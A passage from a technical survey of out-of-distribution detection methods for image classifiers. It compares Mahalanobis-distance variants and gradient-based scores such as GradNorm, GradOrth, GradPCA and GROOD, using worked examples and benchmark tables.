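Hsu and colleagues also proposed a version of ODIN with a learned temperature. Each logit is a quotient, hₖ(x)/g(x), where g(x) is a number between 0 and 1 that the network computes from the feature vector. Their reasoning is that an ordinary classifier's confidence is conditional on the input being familiar. Suppose the probability that an image is both familiar and a dog is 0.09, and the probability that it is familiar is 0.1. The confidence in "dog" is then 0.09/0.1, or 0.9, even though the image is 90% likely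 to be unfamiliar. The network never learns either probability directly, but the quotient is meant to encourage hₖ to behave like the first and g like the second. For networks trained on CIFAR-100, using the largest hₖ as the score gave an FPR95 of 6.7% on TinyImageNet and 23.0% on SVHN, better than either familiar-only detector in the table. Unlike the original ODIN, this version requires training a new network, and it lowered CIFAR-100 accuracy from 77.0% to 75.9%.

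### Failure on larger images

The familiar-only Mahalanobis detector did much worse on DomainNet, a collection of larger images in several styles. Hsu and colleagues trained a network on photographs of 173 kinds of object. On photographs of other objects, the detector's AUROC was 53.6%, close to chance, against 75.1% for the softmax score. It also did worse than the softmax score on five of the six sets of sketches, line drawings and infographics, although it detected pure noise almost perfectly. ODIN detected changes of style more easily than changes of content. It beat the softmax score on all six of those sets, but its AUROC on the photographs of new objects was only 69.9%.

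Huang, Geng and Li (2021) found a similar failure on ImageNet in *On the Importance of Gradients for Detecting Distributional Shifts in the Wild*, which introduces a score based on weight gradients. They used a ResNetv2-101 and four OOD datasets, covering plants and animals, scenes, places, and textures. Mahalanobis distance had an average AUROC of 62.0%, compared with 79.3% for the softmax score and 82.6% for ODIN. With a DenseNet-121, the Mahalanobis average fell to 46.8%, slightly below chance. Textures were a partial exception, since the Mahalanobis detector had the lowest FPR95 of any method on that dataset with the ResNet, at 52.2%.

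Huang and colleagues suspect that ImageNet's 1,000 classes make the Gaussians harder to fit, but the number of classes can't be the whole explanation, because the distance works on some ImageNet networks and fails on others. *Mahalanobis++* (Müller and Hein, 2025) tested the distance on 44 ImageNet networks, and its average FPR95 over five OOD datasets ranged from 19.7% to 95.5%. The mean across networks was 42.5%, better than the softmax score's 52.7%. The paper used only the last feature vector, as most recent work does, and many of the networks had first trained on a larger image collection.

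### Subtracting a background distance

One repair came from *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection* (2021). Its relative Mahalanobis distance compares each class with a background Gaussian, which is fitted to the whole training set without regard to labels. As *Adversarial vulnerability of powerful near out-of-distribution detection* (2022) writes it, the distance for class k is

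RMDₖ = MDₖ − MD₀

where MDₖ is the squared distance to class k and MD₀ is the squared distance to the background. The detector uses the smallest value over the classes, with the sign reversed.

The subtraction removes variation unrelated to the classes. Suppose two classes have means of −3 and 3 in the first of two features, with a variance of 1 within each class, so that the feature's variance over the whole training set is 10. In the second feature, both classes have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. A familiar image at (3, 3) is typical of its class in the first feature but unusual in the second. An unfamiliar image at (1, 0) falls between the classes.

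| Input | Distance to nearest class | Distance to background | Relative distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar, (3, 3) | 9 | 9.9 | −0.9 |
| Unfamiliar, (1, 0) | 4 | 0.1 | 3.9 |

The ordinary distance ranks the unfamiliar image as more familiar, and the relative distance corrects the order. The same subtraction can hide an input that is unusual only in the second feature. An image at (3, 10) is 10 standard deviations out in that feature, but its relative distance is also −0.9.

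The relative distance needs no retraining or OOD data, and its paper reports an AUROC gain of up to 15% on a genomics test. The benefit was less consistent in Müller and Hein's comparison, where the relative distance lowered the average FPR95 only from 42.5% to 41.8%. It lowered the FPR95 of one transformer, SwinV2-B, from 41.6% to 36.9%, but raised that of a ResNet-101 from 45.9% to 55.6%.

### Normalising the features

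Müller and Hein traced much of the variation between networks to the length of the feature vectors. If features were Gaussian with a shared covariance, vectors with about a thousand entries would have similar lengths within a class, because random variation across so many entries averages out. In SwinV2-B, lengths varied far more than that, both within and between classes.

Different classes then have different spreads, and a single covariance matrix fits none of them well. Suppose features along one direction have a standard deviation of 1 in a tight class and 3 in a loose class of the same size. The shared variance is 5, the average of 1 and 9. An input 3 units from the tight class's mean is three standard deviations away, while one 3 units from the loose class's mean is only one standard deviation away, which is ordinary. The shared matrix gives both inputs a squared distance of 1.8.

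In SwinV2-B, images with short feature vectors consistently got small Mahalanobis distances, whether or not they resembled the training data. Many OOD images had short vectors, so the detector accepted them. Short vectors also lower softmax confidence, so they can help the softmax score detect OOD images while causing the Mahalanobis detector to miss them. This also explains some odd failures, such as accepting single-colour images, which often produce weak activations throughout the network.

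Mahalanobis++ divides each feature vector by its length before computing the class means, the covariance and the distance. The vectors (3, 4) and (30, 40) both become (0.6, 0.8), so only direction matters. This reduced the average FPR95 over the 44 networks from 42.5% to 34.9%. The best earlier alternatives, including relative distance, were all near 42%. Normalising the features for relative distance too reduced its average to 38.9%. With SwinV2-B, the ordinary distance failed ten of 17 simple synthetic tests, while the normalised distance failed none.

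Normalisation improved detection for 41 of the 44 networks. Two of the three exceptions were vision transformers trained with a particular mix of augmentation and regularisation. Their feature lengths already behaved roughly as the Gaussian model predicts, and normalisation raised their FPR95 by two to three points. The third was a ResNet-50, whose FPR95 rose from 49.5% to 52.0%.

Mahalanobis++ has no input step, layer weights or other settings to tune, so it needs neither OOD images nor a backward pass through the network.

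## The size of the weight gradient: GradNorm and what explains it

ODIN and the original Mahalanobis detector use the input gradient to alter a test image before scoring it. A detector can also use the size of the parameter gradient as the score. It computes this gradient for a single test image, with a substitute target in place of the missing label, and leaves the weights unchanged.

Two groups of researchers built detectors on this idea in 2020 and 2021. One predicted that unfamiliar images would produce larger gradients than familiar ones, and the other predicted the reverse.

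### Unfamiliar images as harder to learn

*Gradients as a Measure of Uncertainty in Neural Networks* (Lee and AlRegib, 2020) uses the size of the gradient to measure how much a trained network would have to change to represent an image properly. The reasoning is that training makes large updates when the network's predictions are far from the correct labels.

The target was a "confounding label", meaning one that no training image has. In the paper's example, a network has been trained on images of dogs and horses, and the target is "car". For a photograph of a dog, the network already has suitable features and would only need to connect them to the new label. For an unfamiliar image, it would also need new features, so the gradient should be larger.

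In the experiments, the confounding label marks every class as correct, and the loss is binary cross-entropy, which treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question. The method records the squared length of the gradient for each layer's weights and biases. A second, much smaller network uses these numbers to classify the image as familiar or unfamiliar.

In a ResNet-18 trained on MNIST, the gradients were clearly smaller for handwritten digits than for photographs and house numbers, though some layers separated them better than others. The loss values overlapped. With CIFAR-10 as the training data, the detector reached an AUROC of 99.8% on SVHN, 93.2% on TinyImageNet and 99.9% on LSUN. With SVHN as the training data, it reached at least 99.8% on all three OOD sets.

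These figures are hard to compare with those of other detectors because Lee and AlRegib trained the second network on gradients from the same OOD dataset they tested it on. Huang and colleagues repeated the method on ImageNet, using random noise as the only unfamiliar examples in training. The method's average FPR95 over four OOD datasets was 70.2%, although it did well on textures, at 43.4%. Noise is a poor substitute for real outliers, so this result probably understates how well the method could work with better training examples.

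A follow-up from the same group, *Probing the Purview of Neural Networks via Gradient Analysis* (Lee, Lehman and colleagues, 2023), gives a clearer sign of the limits. They again trained a detector for each OOD dataset. For a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, with CIFAR-100 as the OOD data, the detector reached an AUROC of 85.8%, below the plain softmax score's 87.7%, even though it had learned from CIFAR-100 images. The gap in gradient size shrank as the training and OOD datasets became more alike. It was also wider for a network trained on MNIST than for networks trained on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. In their view, varied training data gives a network features that can represent more kinds of unfamiliar image.

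### Familiar images as farther from a uniform prediction

Huang and colleagues called their score GradNorm, short for gradient norm. Its loss is the KL divergence between the uniform distribution, which gives every class equal probability, and the prediction. A familiar image usually gets a confident prediction, which is far from uniform, so the gradient should be large. An image that gets nearly equal probabilities should give a small gradient.

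The two predictions can both be correct because they involve different losses. Suppose a network with ten classes gives an unfamiliar image a logit of −5 for every class. The softmax probabilities are all 0.1, which matches GradNorm's target exactly, so GradNorm's gradient is zero. If Lee and AlRegib's loss converts each logit into its own yes-or-no probability, as is usual, each class gets a probability of about 0.007. The target is 1, so the gradient is large.

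The conflict persists in the literature. *Gradient Short-Circuit* (2025) supports its method by citing both GradNorm and a finding by Mu and colleagues that gradients tend to be larger and more erratic for OOD inputs.

### The gradient of the last layer

GradNorm uses only the weights of the final linear layer, which allows an exact formula. As in the confidence loss and Outlier Exposure, the derivative with respect to the logit of class k is pₖ − 1/K, where K is the number of classes. The weight that connects feature i to class k multiplies the feature's activation zᵢ, so its derivative is

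zᵢ · (pₖ − 1/K)

GradNorm adds up the absolute values of these derivatives, a measure of size known as the L1 norm. Each derivative is a product of one number from the feature vector and one from the prediction, so the sum splits into two factors:

S(x) = ‖z‖₁ · Σₖ |pₖ − 1/K|

Here ‖z‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the features. The first factor is the feature term, and the second is the output term. With three classes, the formula gives these scores:

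| Feature term | Probabilities | Output term | GradNorm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.9, 0.05, 0.05 | 1.13 | 22.7 |
| 12 | 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | 0.33 | 4.0 |
| 12 | 0.9, 0.05, 0.05 | 1.13 | 13.6 |

The first row might be a typical familiar image, the second an unfamiliar image with an uncertain prediction, and the third an unfamiliar image with a confident prediction. The softmax score is the same for the first and third rows because their probabilities are the same. GradNorm gives the third row a lower score than the first because its features are weaker.

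The output term also differs from the softmax score when a network splits its probability among several classes. Suppose an ImageNet network with 1,000 classes gives ten similar dog breeds a probability of 0.1 each. The softmax score is only 0.1, but the output term is 1.98, almost the same as the 2.00 it would be if the network were certain of one breed. The output term measures how much of the probability has moved away from an even spread over all the classes, so it is barely lower for an image that is familiar but ambiguous.

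### Results on ImageNet and smaller datasets

The main test by Huang and colleagues is the one in which Mahalanobis distance did badly, on a ResNetv2-101 trained on ImageNet. Its plants and animals come from iNaturalist and its scenes from SUN and Places, all from categories absent from ImageNet. FPR95 in per cent:

| Score | iNaturalist | SUN | Places | Textures | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
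| Softmax score | 63.7 | 80.0 | 81.4 | 82.7 | 77.0 |
| Energy score | 64.9 | 65.3 | 73.0 | 80.9 | 71.0 |
| Feature term alone | 77.8 | 61.9 | 76.4 | 67.8 | 71.0 |
| Output term alone | 66.1 | 69.5 | 76.0 | 81.1 | 73.2 |
| GradNorm | 50.0 | 46.5 | 60.9 | 61.4 | 54.7 |

Neither term does much better than the energy score, but their product cuts the average FPR95 by more than 16 points. The two terms must therefore often miss different OOD images. Even so, GradNorm accepts over half of the OOD images at this threshold.

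On a DenseNet-121, GradNorm's average FPR95 was 41.0%, against 51.3% for energy, but its AUROC was only 0.8 points higher. On CIFAR-100 with a small ResNet-20, GradNorm's average FPR95 was 56.1%, against 70.6% for energy. Most of that gain came from cropped LSUN scenes and textures. GradNorm did worse than energy on Places, where its FPR95 was 88.7% and energy's was 82.6%.

GradNorm performed worse on larger networks. Within one family of ImageNet models, the average FPR95 was 55.8% for a 101-layer ResNet and 66.2% for a version three times as wide. Huang and colleagues suggest that gradients separate the two kinds of image less well when a network has many more parameters than it needs.

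Lee, Lehman and colleagues later used GradNorm as a baseline and found that it could fail completely. The table gives AUROC in per cent with CIFAR-100 as the OOD data. The last column gives results for their own detector, which they trained on CIFAR-100 images.

| Training data | Network | Softmax score | Energy score | GradNorm | Trained gradient detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | ResNet-18 | 81.3 | 97.6 | 97.3 | 99.4 |
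| SVHN | DenseNet | 91.4 | 86.1 | 37.7 | 99.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 87.7 | 83.3 | 58.9 | 85.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | DenseNet | 87.9 | 83.3 | 71.9 | 82.1 |

GradNorm did worse than chance on the DenseNet trained on house numbers. The softmax score worked well on that network, so the predictions were usually more confident for house numbers than for photographs, and the output term should have ranked the two correctly. The feature term probably caused the failure. It would reverse the order if the photographs activated the features more strongly than the house numbers did.

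### Layer, target and norm

Huang and colleagues also measured how the choice of layers affects the average FPR95 on ImageNet. The gradient of the first block of layers gave 73.5%, that of the fourth block 65.1%, and that of the last layer 54.7%. The gradient of all the weights together gave 69.4%. Adding the earlier layers to the last one made the score worse, perhaps because they contain most of the weights and dominate the sum.

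The choice of target mattered even more. An alternative score used the network's own top class as the target, with the sign reversed because this gradient is usually smaller for familiar images. Its FPR95 on SUN was about 95%, which is 48 points higher than GradNorm's and no better than chance.

With the top class as the target, the L1 norm of the last-layer gradient is 2(1 − p)‖z‖₁, where p is the top probability. For the three images in the worked example, this gives 4.0, 12.0 and 2.4. A confident prediction makes the gradient smaller but strong features make it larger, so the two terms work against each other on a familiar image. The third image has a confident prediction, so it gets the smallest gradient and is rated the most familiar, even though its features are weak. With a uniform target, both terms are usually larger for familiar images.

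The L1 norm gave an FPR95 of 54.7%, and the L2 norm, which squares each derivative before adding, gave 76.8%. Huang and colleagues suggest that the L2 norm gives too much weight to the largest derivatives. For the ten equally likely dog breeds, the output term is 1% lower than for a fully certain prediction under the L1 norm, and 69% lower under the L2 norm. The L2 norm therefore penalises ambiguity heavily, much as the softmax score does, and its FPR95 is almost the same as the softmax score's 77.0%.

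Huang and colleagues describe GradNorm as free of settings to tune. That is true for someone who uses it as published, but they compared layers and norms on the same four OOD datasets used for the main results. The margins over the L2 norm and the full gradient are too large for this to matter much, but other choices were closer. An L0.8 norm averaged 55.8%, barely worse than L1, and did much better on textures, with 33.4% against GradNorm's 61.4%. Doubling the temperature from its default of 1 improved the results on both scene datasets and worsened them on the other two.

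### Whether familiar images have stronger features

GradNorm relies on familiar images producing larger feature vectors than unfamiliar ones, and there is some reason to expect this from training. *Block Selection Method for Using Feature Norm in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2022) points out that minimising the cross-entropy loss encourages long feature vectors. Longer vectors widen the gaps between logits, which lowers the loss for images the network already classifies correctly. Training encourages this only for images in the training set. The same paper warns that unrecognisable or adversarial images can still activate a network's filters strongly.

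Recent measurements mostly agree. *DAVIS* (2026) finds that the mean, standard deviation and maximum of the activations are higher for familiar images in most feature dimensions. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025) finds that the features of familiar images also typically lie farther from the overall mean.

Müller and Hein dispute that this holds for networks in general. They say that much of the earlier evidence came from simple networks trained for far longer than usual. In some networks, such as SwinV2-B, feature length varies between classes. A familiar image from a class with short features could then score lower on GradNorm than an unfamiliar image that the network assigns to a class with long features. The below-chance DenseNet result is consistent with their doubt.

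The two terms also overlap. *Feature Density Estimation for Out-of-Distribution Detection via Normalizing Flows* (2024) finds that longer feature vectors go with larger logits and higher class probabilities, as the equation for the logits suggests. GradNorm therefore counts feature vector length twice, once directly and once through the softmax. When unfamiliar images have longer feature vectors than familiar ones, both terms can be wrong at the same time.

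### Scores without a gradient

With this formula, you can calculate GradNorm without a backward pass, by multiplying one number computed from the feature vector by another computed from the predicted probabilities. Igoe, Chung and colleagues (2022) argued in *How Useful are Gradients for OOD Detection Really?* that the gradient adds nothing beyond these two numbers, and that other ways of combining features and outputs work better.

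They began by showing that GradNorm's particular gradient is not special. Their own score, ExGrad, computes the gradient for each possible label in turn, measures its size, and averages the sizes using the network's own probabilities as weights. For the last layer, this works out as

2‖z‖₁ · Σₖ pₖ(1 − pₖ)

The output term is now small for a confident prediction, but the feature term is still usually large for a familiar image. ExGrad gives 7.4, 14.9 and 4.4 for the three images in the worked example, so it makes the same mistake as the score that uses the top class as the target.

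Igoe and colleagues tested both scores on networks trained on MNIST, SVHN and CIFAR-10, each with the other two datasets as OOD inputs. ExGrad's AUROC averaged 92.5% over the six pairs, ahead of GradNorm's 90.6%. But the output terms did better without the features. GradNorm's output term averaged 93.5% and beat the full score on five of the six pairs. The exception was the CIFAR-10 network with SVHN as the OOD inputs, where GradNorm reached 99.5% and its output term 94.8%.

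They then took four output terms and tested each alone and multiplied by the feature term, both on the six small pairs and on the ImageNet benchmark from the GradNorm paper. Average AUROC in per cent:

| Output term | Small pairs, alone | Small pairs, times features | ImageNet, alone | ImageNet, times features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax score | 93.2 | 91.3 | 79.2 | 82.1 |
| Energy score | 91.0 | 89.6 | 82.7 | 87.9 |
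| GradNorm's output term | 93.5 | 90.6 (GradNorm) | 81.6 | 86.4 (GradNorm) |
| ExGrad's output term, reversed | 93.3 | 86.5 | 79.9 | 74.8 |

On the small datasets, multiplying by the feature term lowered the average for every output term, which accounts for much of GradNorm's deficit there. The plain softmax score does about as well on these datasets as anything in the table. On ImageNet, the feature term improved three of the four output terms by 3 to 5 points. The best combination was energy times the feature term, which beat GradNorm on all four OOD datasets and needs no gradient.

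Igoe and colleagues could not explain why the features hurt ExGrad's output term on ImageNet, but suspected the large number of classes. The product of the output and feature terms reached 74.8%, 78.7%, 72.9% and 72.9% on the four OOD datasets, close to the 74.3%, 78.7%, 72.8% and 72.8% that Huang and colleagues had measured for the feature term alone. The output term therefore had almost no effect on the product. A simpler explanation may be that the code averaged over the 1,000 classes instead of summing, which would keep the output term between 0.999 and 1.

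The paper's highest average AUROC on the ImageNet benchmark is 91.7%, for energy multiplied by the L0.3 norm of the features. Norms of an order this low depend more on how many features are active than on how strongly they activate. Igoe and colleagues found this combination by trying 48 pairs of output term and feature norm on the test data, and acknowledge that this makes the comparison unfair. The 87.9% figure also comes from a choice made on the test data, but among far fewer candidates.

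### A test for feature learning

Igoe and colleagues also challenged Lee and AlRegib's explanation, which they call the feature-extraction hypothesis. They argue first that fitting one image to a uniform target only requires changing the network's output for that image. Adjusting the last layer can do this without the network learning anything about the image's content, so a large gradient doesn't prove that features are missing.

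They then designed BatchGrad, a score that should depend on the network's features. It adds the loss on one training image from each class to the loss on the test image, so that the weights have to fit the test image while still fitting the training images. If gradients reflect a need for new features, the gradient of the whole network should detect OOD inputs better than that of the last layer, because most of a network's layers extract features. But the last-layer version did better, with an average AUROC of 92.5% over the six small pairs, compared with 78.7% for the full version.

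The averages overstate this result. With CIFAR-10 as the training data, the full version scored 50.5% and 50.2% on the two pairs, which is about chance. On the other four pairs, both versions averaged about 93%, so the whole gap comes from the CIFAR-10 network. The full gradient of ExGrad, which leaves out the extra training images, reached about 92% on that network, so the combined loss seems to have caused the near-chance scores there. On the other four pairs, the full gradient did about as well as the alternative, which is only mild evidence against the hypothesis.

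BatchGrad also takes its labels for the test image from the network's own predictions. If the network confidently labels an unfamiliar image as a dog, the score measures how hard it would be to fit the label "dog", which the network already assigns. Lee and AlRegib chose a confounding label to avoid this. The experiments by Igoe and colleagues cast doubt on the explanation but do not test Lee and AlRegib's detector. Igoe and colleagues treat its loss as the same one that GradNorm uses, and they did not test the separate yes-or-no questions or the list of gradient sizes by layer.

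### What the weight gradient could still add

A score computed from the last-layer gradient can't contain information that the feature vector and the predicted probabilities lack. This case against gradients doesn't depend on any experiment, because each entry of the gradient is one feature times one number from the prediction, so the features and probabilities determine the whole gradient. Huang and colleagues published the same formula and attribute GradNorm's success to the joint information in features and outputs. The two groups therefore agree about where the information is, but disagree about whether to credit the gradient for GradNorm's success.

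One defense of GradNorm is that the gradient supplied a good way to combine the two terms, one that avoids a weakness of the better-performing alternative, energy times features. The classification loss doesn't fix the level of the energy score, so the score can be negative, and a larger feature term would then make an image look less familiar. GradNorm's output term is never negative. Igoe and colleagues tested energy times features on a single ImageNet network, so it is unclear how often the problem arises.

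The formula doesn't cover the earlier layers. Their gradients also depend on activations inside the network and on the weights that connect these layers to the output, which the final features and probabilities don't fully determine. The experiments so far show only that adding up the sizes of these gradients is a poor way to use them. Lee and AlRegib's detector, which keeps a separate number for each layer, separated some pairs of datasets almost perfectly, but it was trained on examples from both datasets in each pair. We don't yet know whether the earlier layers' gradients help detect OOD inputs from an unknown source.

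The critique also concerns classifiers, whereas *Approximations to the Fisher Information Metric of Deep Generative Models* (2024) uses the gradients of generative models, which have no class probabilities from which to compute GradNorm's output term. In its discussion of classifiers, the paper mentions the criticism by Igoe and colleagues alongside methods that use the gradient's direction. The norm of the last layer's gradient depends on the features only through their total size. Two images can have the same total with entirely different features active. Their gradients then point in different directions, but GradNorm can't tell them apart if their predictions are equally far from uniform.

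## The direction of the gradient: subspaces and prototypes

Some detectors use the gradient's direction, which GradNorm discards. They rely on the tendency of images of the same class to produce gradients that point in similar directions. The gradients of familiar images therefore lie close to a subspace (a line, a plane or a higher-dimensional equivalent) with far fewer dimensions than the network has weights. Training does not keep the gradients of unfamiliar images close to that subspace.

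Suppose a network has only two weights, and the gradients of familiar images all lie along the direction (0.8, 0.6). The dot product of a test gradient with this direction gives the length of the gradient's component inside the subspace, and the rest of the gradient is perpendicular to the subspace.

| Test gradient | Total length | Length inside | Length outside | Share inside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
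| (4, 3) | 5 | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| (5, 0) | 5 | 4 | 3 | 0.8 |
| (−3, 4) | 5 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| (10, 0) | 10 | 8 | 6 | 0.8 |

A norm can't separate the three gradients of length 5. Both the length inside and the share inside rank (4, 3) as the most familiar of the three, but they rank (10, 0) and (4, 3) in opposite orders, because (10, 0) has a greater length inside and a smaller share. A detector that uses the length inside therefore depends partly on the size of the gradient.

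### Projecting the last-layer gradient

*GradOrth* (Behpour, Doan and colleagues, 2023) scores an input by the length of the part of its gradient that lies inside the subspace, and flags low scores as OOD. It uses only the last layer's gradient and computes the subspace from features instead of gradients. This works because the last-layer gradient is the outer product of the prediction errors and the feature vector. Every row is a multiple of the feature vector, so the gradient lies in the subspace if the feature vector does.

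To find the subspace, they pass a small sample of training images through the network, ten per class for ImageNet and five for CIFAR. Singular value decomposition then lists the main directions of these feature vectors in order of importance, and the detector stores as many as it needs to account for 97% of their total squared length. For the 2,048 features of a ResNet-50, that is at most 4.2 million numbers. At test time, the detector computes the gradient, projects it onto the stored directions and takes the L2 norm. Because of the outer product, the result is

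S(x) = ‖e‖ · ‖Pz‖

where e is the vector of prediction errors and Pz is the part of the feature vector inside the subspace. Like GradNorm, this is an output term times a feature term and needs no backward pass.

The choice of target matters here too. If the target is the network's own top class, e is nearly zero for a confident prediction, so the detector would flag the images the network classifies most confidently. The paper's main text doesn't specify the target for test images.

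On ImageNet with a ResNet-50, GradOrth's FPR95 averaged 18.9% over the four OOD datasets used to test GradNorm. (The paper gives the average as 18.57%, but its four results average 18.88%.) GradNorm averaged 40.3%, and ASH, which removes most of the activations from the feature vector, averaged 22.7%. With CIFAR-100 and a DenseNet, GradOrth's FPR95 was 33.4% and ASH's was 41.4%.

*GradPCA* (Seleznova, Chou et al., 2025) tested GradOrth on other networks, where it did far worse. Its FPR95 was 93.5% and 83.7% on two CIFAR-100 networks, compared with 69.0% and 71.7% for the softmax score, and it exceeded 90% on two ImageNet networks. The new implementation may have differed from the original, for instance in its choice of target, but GradOrth's original results don't automatically carry over to a new network.

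### Reducing the full gradient

*Low-Dimensional Gradient Helps Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2023) uses the gradient with respect to all the weights. The method needs no label because it differentiates the energy score, which gives an average of the logits' gradients weighted by the predicted probabilities. It subtracts the mean training gradient and usually rescales each entry by its normal variation.

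Wu and colleagues then project the result onto one of two subspaces. The first comes from principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which the training gradients vary most. They keep 200 of these for most CIFAR-10 networks. The second takes less computation and uses the mean gradient of each class as a direction. Both methods reduce an image's gradient to a short list of numbers that other detectors can use in place of features. A nearest-neighbour detector measures the distance from this list to those of training images and labels the image OOD if the distance is large. For the softmax and energy scores, they train a small linear classifier on the reduced gradients and compute the scores from its outputs. High scores indicate familiar images.

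Wu and colleagues' measurements on a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 support the idea of a subspace. On average, CIFAR-10 test images had 8% of their gradient's length outside the 200 directions, while images of house numbers had 87%. The reduced gradient leaves out this outside part, although its share of the length separates the two groups well. The researchers say that calculating the outside part takes too much computation, but if the stored directions are perpendicular unit vectors, its squared length is the gradient's total squared length minus the squared length inside the subspace.

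The reduced gradient is useful even without the outside part. Nearest neighbours on its 200 numbers gave an average FPR95 of 21.6% on CIFAR-10, compared with 27.6% on ordinary features. However, BATS, a method that limits extreme feature values, reached 21.7% without gradients. With only the ten class means as directions, the gradient method's FPR95 rose to 39.1%.

On ImageNet, Wu and colleagues used class means throughout. The table gives FPR95 in per cent for ReAct, which caps unusually large values before computing the energy score:

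| Network | Features, four-dataset average | Gradients, four-dataset average | Gradients, Places only |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 30.7 | 23.0 | 0.0 |
| MobileNet-v2 | 50.1 | 45.5 | 57.1 |
| DenseNet-121 | 43.5 | 40.7 | 39.0 |
| ViT-B/16 | 33.3 | 23.8 | 37.0 |

The perfect result on Places is suspicious. Places and SUN both contain photographs of scenes, yet the same ResNet-50 detector accepted 45.3% of SUN images. Wu and colleagues attribute the result to a large gap between ImageNet and Places in gradient space, but the other networks didn't show this gap. A difference in how they prepared the images could also explain the result. Without Places, the ResNet-50 averages are 30.7% for gradients and 29.8% for features, so the advantage disappears. The gains on the other three networks don't depend on the Places result.

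The method requires a lot of computation and storage. Finding 200 principal components for the ResNet-18 took 14 hours on four GPUs, while computing the class means took about 20 seconds. For a ResNet-50 with 1,000 classes, the stored directions contain about 25.6 billion numbers, or 102 gigabytes at four bytes each. Scoring one image took about 0.7 seconds, nearly all of it for the backward pass.

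### GradPCA and the neural tangent kernel

GradPCA combines class means with PCA and justifies this by the neural tangent kernel, which measures how strongly a training step on one input changes the network's output for another. For a network with a single output f, the kernel is the dot product of the two inputs' parameter gradients:

Θ(x, x′) = ∇f(x) · ∇f(x′)

A small training step that raises f(x) moves the weights by η∇f(x), where η is the step size, so f(x′) changes by about η · Θ(x, x′). If the gradients at x and x′ are (4, 3) and (3, 4), the kernel is 24, and a step of size 0.01 raises f(x′) by about 0.24. If they are (4, 3) and (−3, 4), the kernel is 0 and the step has almost no effect on f(x′).

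In well-trained classifiers, the kernel tends to align with the classes, becoming large for two images of the same class and small for images of different classes. Ideally, it has the same value for every pair within a class, including an image paired with itself. This requires every image in a class to have the same gradient, so all the gradients lie in the subspace spanned by the class means.

The detector computes the mean gradient of each class, subtracts the overall mean and applies PCA to the results. It keeps enough components to explain 99% of the variance, and these span the subspace. By default, it uses the gradient of the average logit with respect to the last hidden layer's weights, which doesn't require a label. At test time, it subtracts the same overall mean from the image's gradient and projects the result onto the subspace. It then divides the projection's length by the length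 of the centred gradient, so doubling the centred gradient doesn't change the score. Images with a low score are classified as OOD.

Seleznova and colleagues prove that if the gradients of familiar inputs lie exactly in a subspace, then an input whose gradient lies partly outside must be OOD, provided the gradient changes continuously around that input. With an imperfect estimate of the subspace, the guarantee covers only inputs whose squared share inside is below

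1 − 2ε / (λ − ε)

Here λ measures how much the true gradients vary along the direction of the subspace in which they vary least, and ε is the error in estimating the variation. If λ is 11 and ε is 1, the limit is 0.8. Once ε reaches a third of λ, the limit is zero and the guarantee covers nothing. The proof also does not apply to OOD inputs whose gradients lie inside the subspace.

Alignment can be far from perfect. In Wu and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network, the gradients of familiar test images had 68% of their length outside the subspace of the ten class means. Wu and colleagues measured rescaled gradients of the whole network, so the gradients GradPCA uses may align better. GradPCA can still work with imperfect alignment, as long as the gradients of unfamiliar images lie even further outside the subspace.

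GradPCA has to store roughly one gradient per class, so it uses only some of the weights. It processed more than 100 ImageNet images a second. On CIFAR, it was about as fast as the softmax score.

### Pretrained features and the choice of detector

Seleznova and colleagues, who published GradPCA at the ICLR conference in 2026, also found that the best kind of detector depends on how the network was trained. They compared pairs of networks with similar accuracy, one first trained on ImageNet-21k, a larger collection, and the other trained only on the target dataset. The table gives average AUROC in per cent. DICE keeps only a network's most important weights, and the two versions of GAIA look for abnormal gradients with respect to a network's activations.

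| Detector | CIFAR-100, pretrained | CIFAR-100, not pretrained | ImageNet, pretrained | ImageNet, not pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy score | 85.5 | 84.3 | 67.6 | 83.9 |
| GAIA-A | 81.3 | 85.8 | 47.4 | 87.9 |
| GAIA-Z | 64.0 | 88.6 | 68.7 | 72.7 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 90.7 | 83.7 | 74.7 | 43.6 |
| Nearest neighbours | 92.2 | 83.9 | 73.0 | 61.3 |
| DICE | 93.2 | 82.8 | 70.6 | 91.7 |
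| GradPCA | 94.0 | 86.0 | 82.1 | 90.2 |

Mahalanobis distance and nearest neighbours, which measure departures from the regular structure of familiar data, did better than the energy score on both pretrained networks and worse on the other two. GAIA, which detects signs of abnormal behaviour, did better without pretraining. Seleznova and colleagues suspect that general-purpose features suppress the irregularities that methods like GAIA rely on. GradPCA was first or second by AUROC in every column, though Mahalanobis distance had a lower FPR95 on the pretrained ImageNet network (62.0% against 66.2%).

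Pretraining may not be the only cause, because the networks in each pair also differ in depth or design. DICE doesn't fit the pattern well, since it did best on the ImageNet network without pretraining and second best on the pretrained CIFAR-100 network.

### Gradients at an artificial outlier

*GROOD* (ElAraby, Sahoo and colleagues, 2023; published in the journal TMLR in 2025) differentiates with respect to a point in feature space instead of the weights. It computes a prototype for each class, the mean of that class's feature vectors, and adds one artificial OOD prototype, q. To construct q, it averages a training image's early-layer activations with the early-layer prototype of the class the network ranks second for that image, then passes the mixture through the remaining layers. It repeats this many times and takes the mean of the outputs as q.

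The method replaces the logits with negative distances to the prototypes and applies a softmax. For a feature vector z, the gradient of the classification loss with respect to q is then

p_ood(z) · (z − q) / ‖z − q‖

where p_ood is the probability assigned to the OOD prototype. The fraction is a direction of length 1, so the gradient's length is p_ood. Suppose there are two classes. A familiar image at distances 1 and 4 from the class prototypes and 3 from q has a gradient of length 0.11. An image at distances 4, 4 and 3 has one of length 0.58. Familiar gradients therefore bunch together near zero, whatever their class, and unfamiliar ones spread out. The score is the distance to the nearest training gradient, and a large distance means OOD.

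In the OpenOOD v1.5 tests, the AUROC figures in per cent, near-OOD then far-OOD, were:

| Detector | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-200 | ImageNet-1K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax score | 88.0 / 90.7 | 80.3 / 77.8 | 83.3 / 90.1 | 76.0 / 85.2 |
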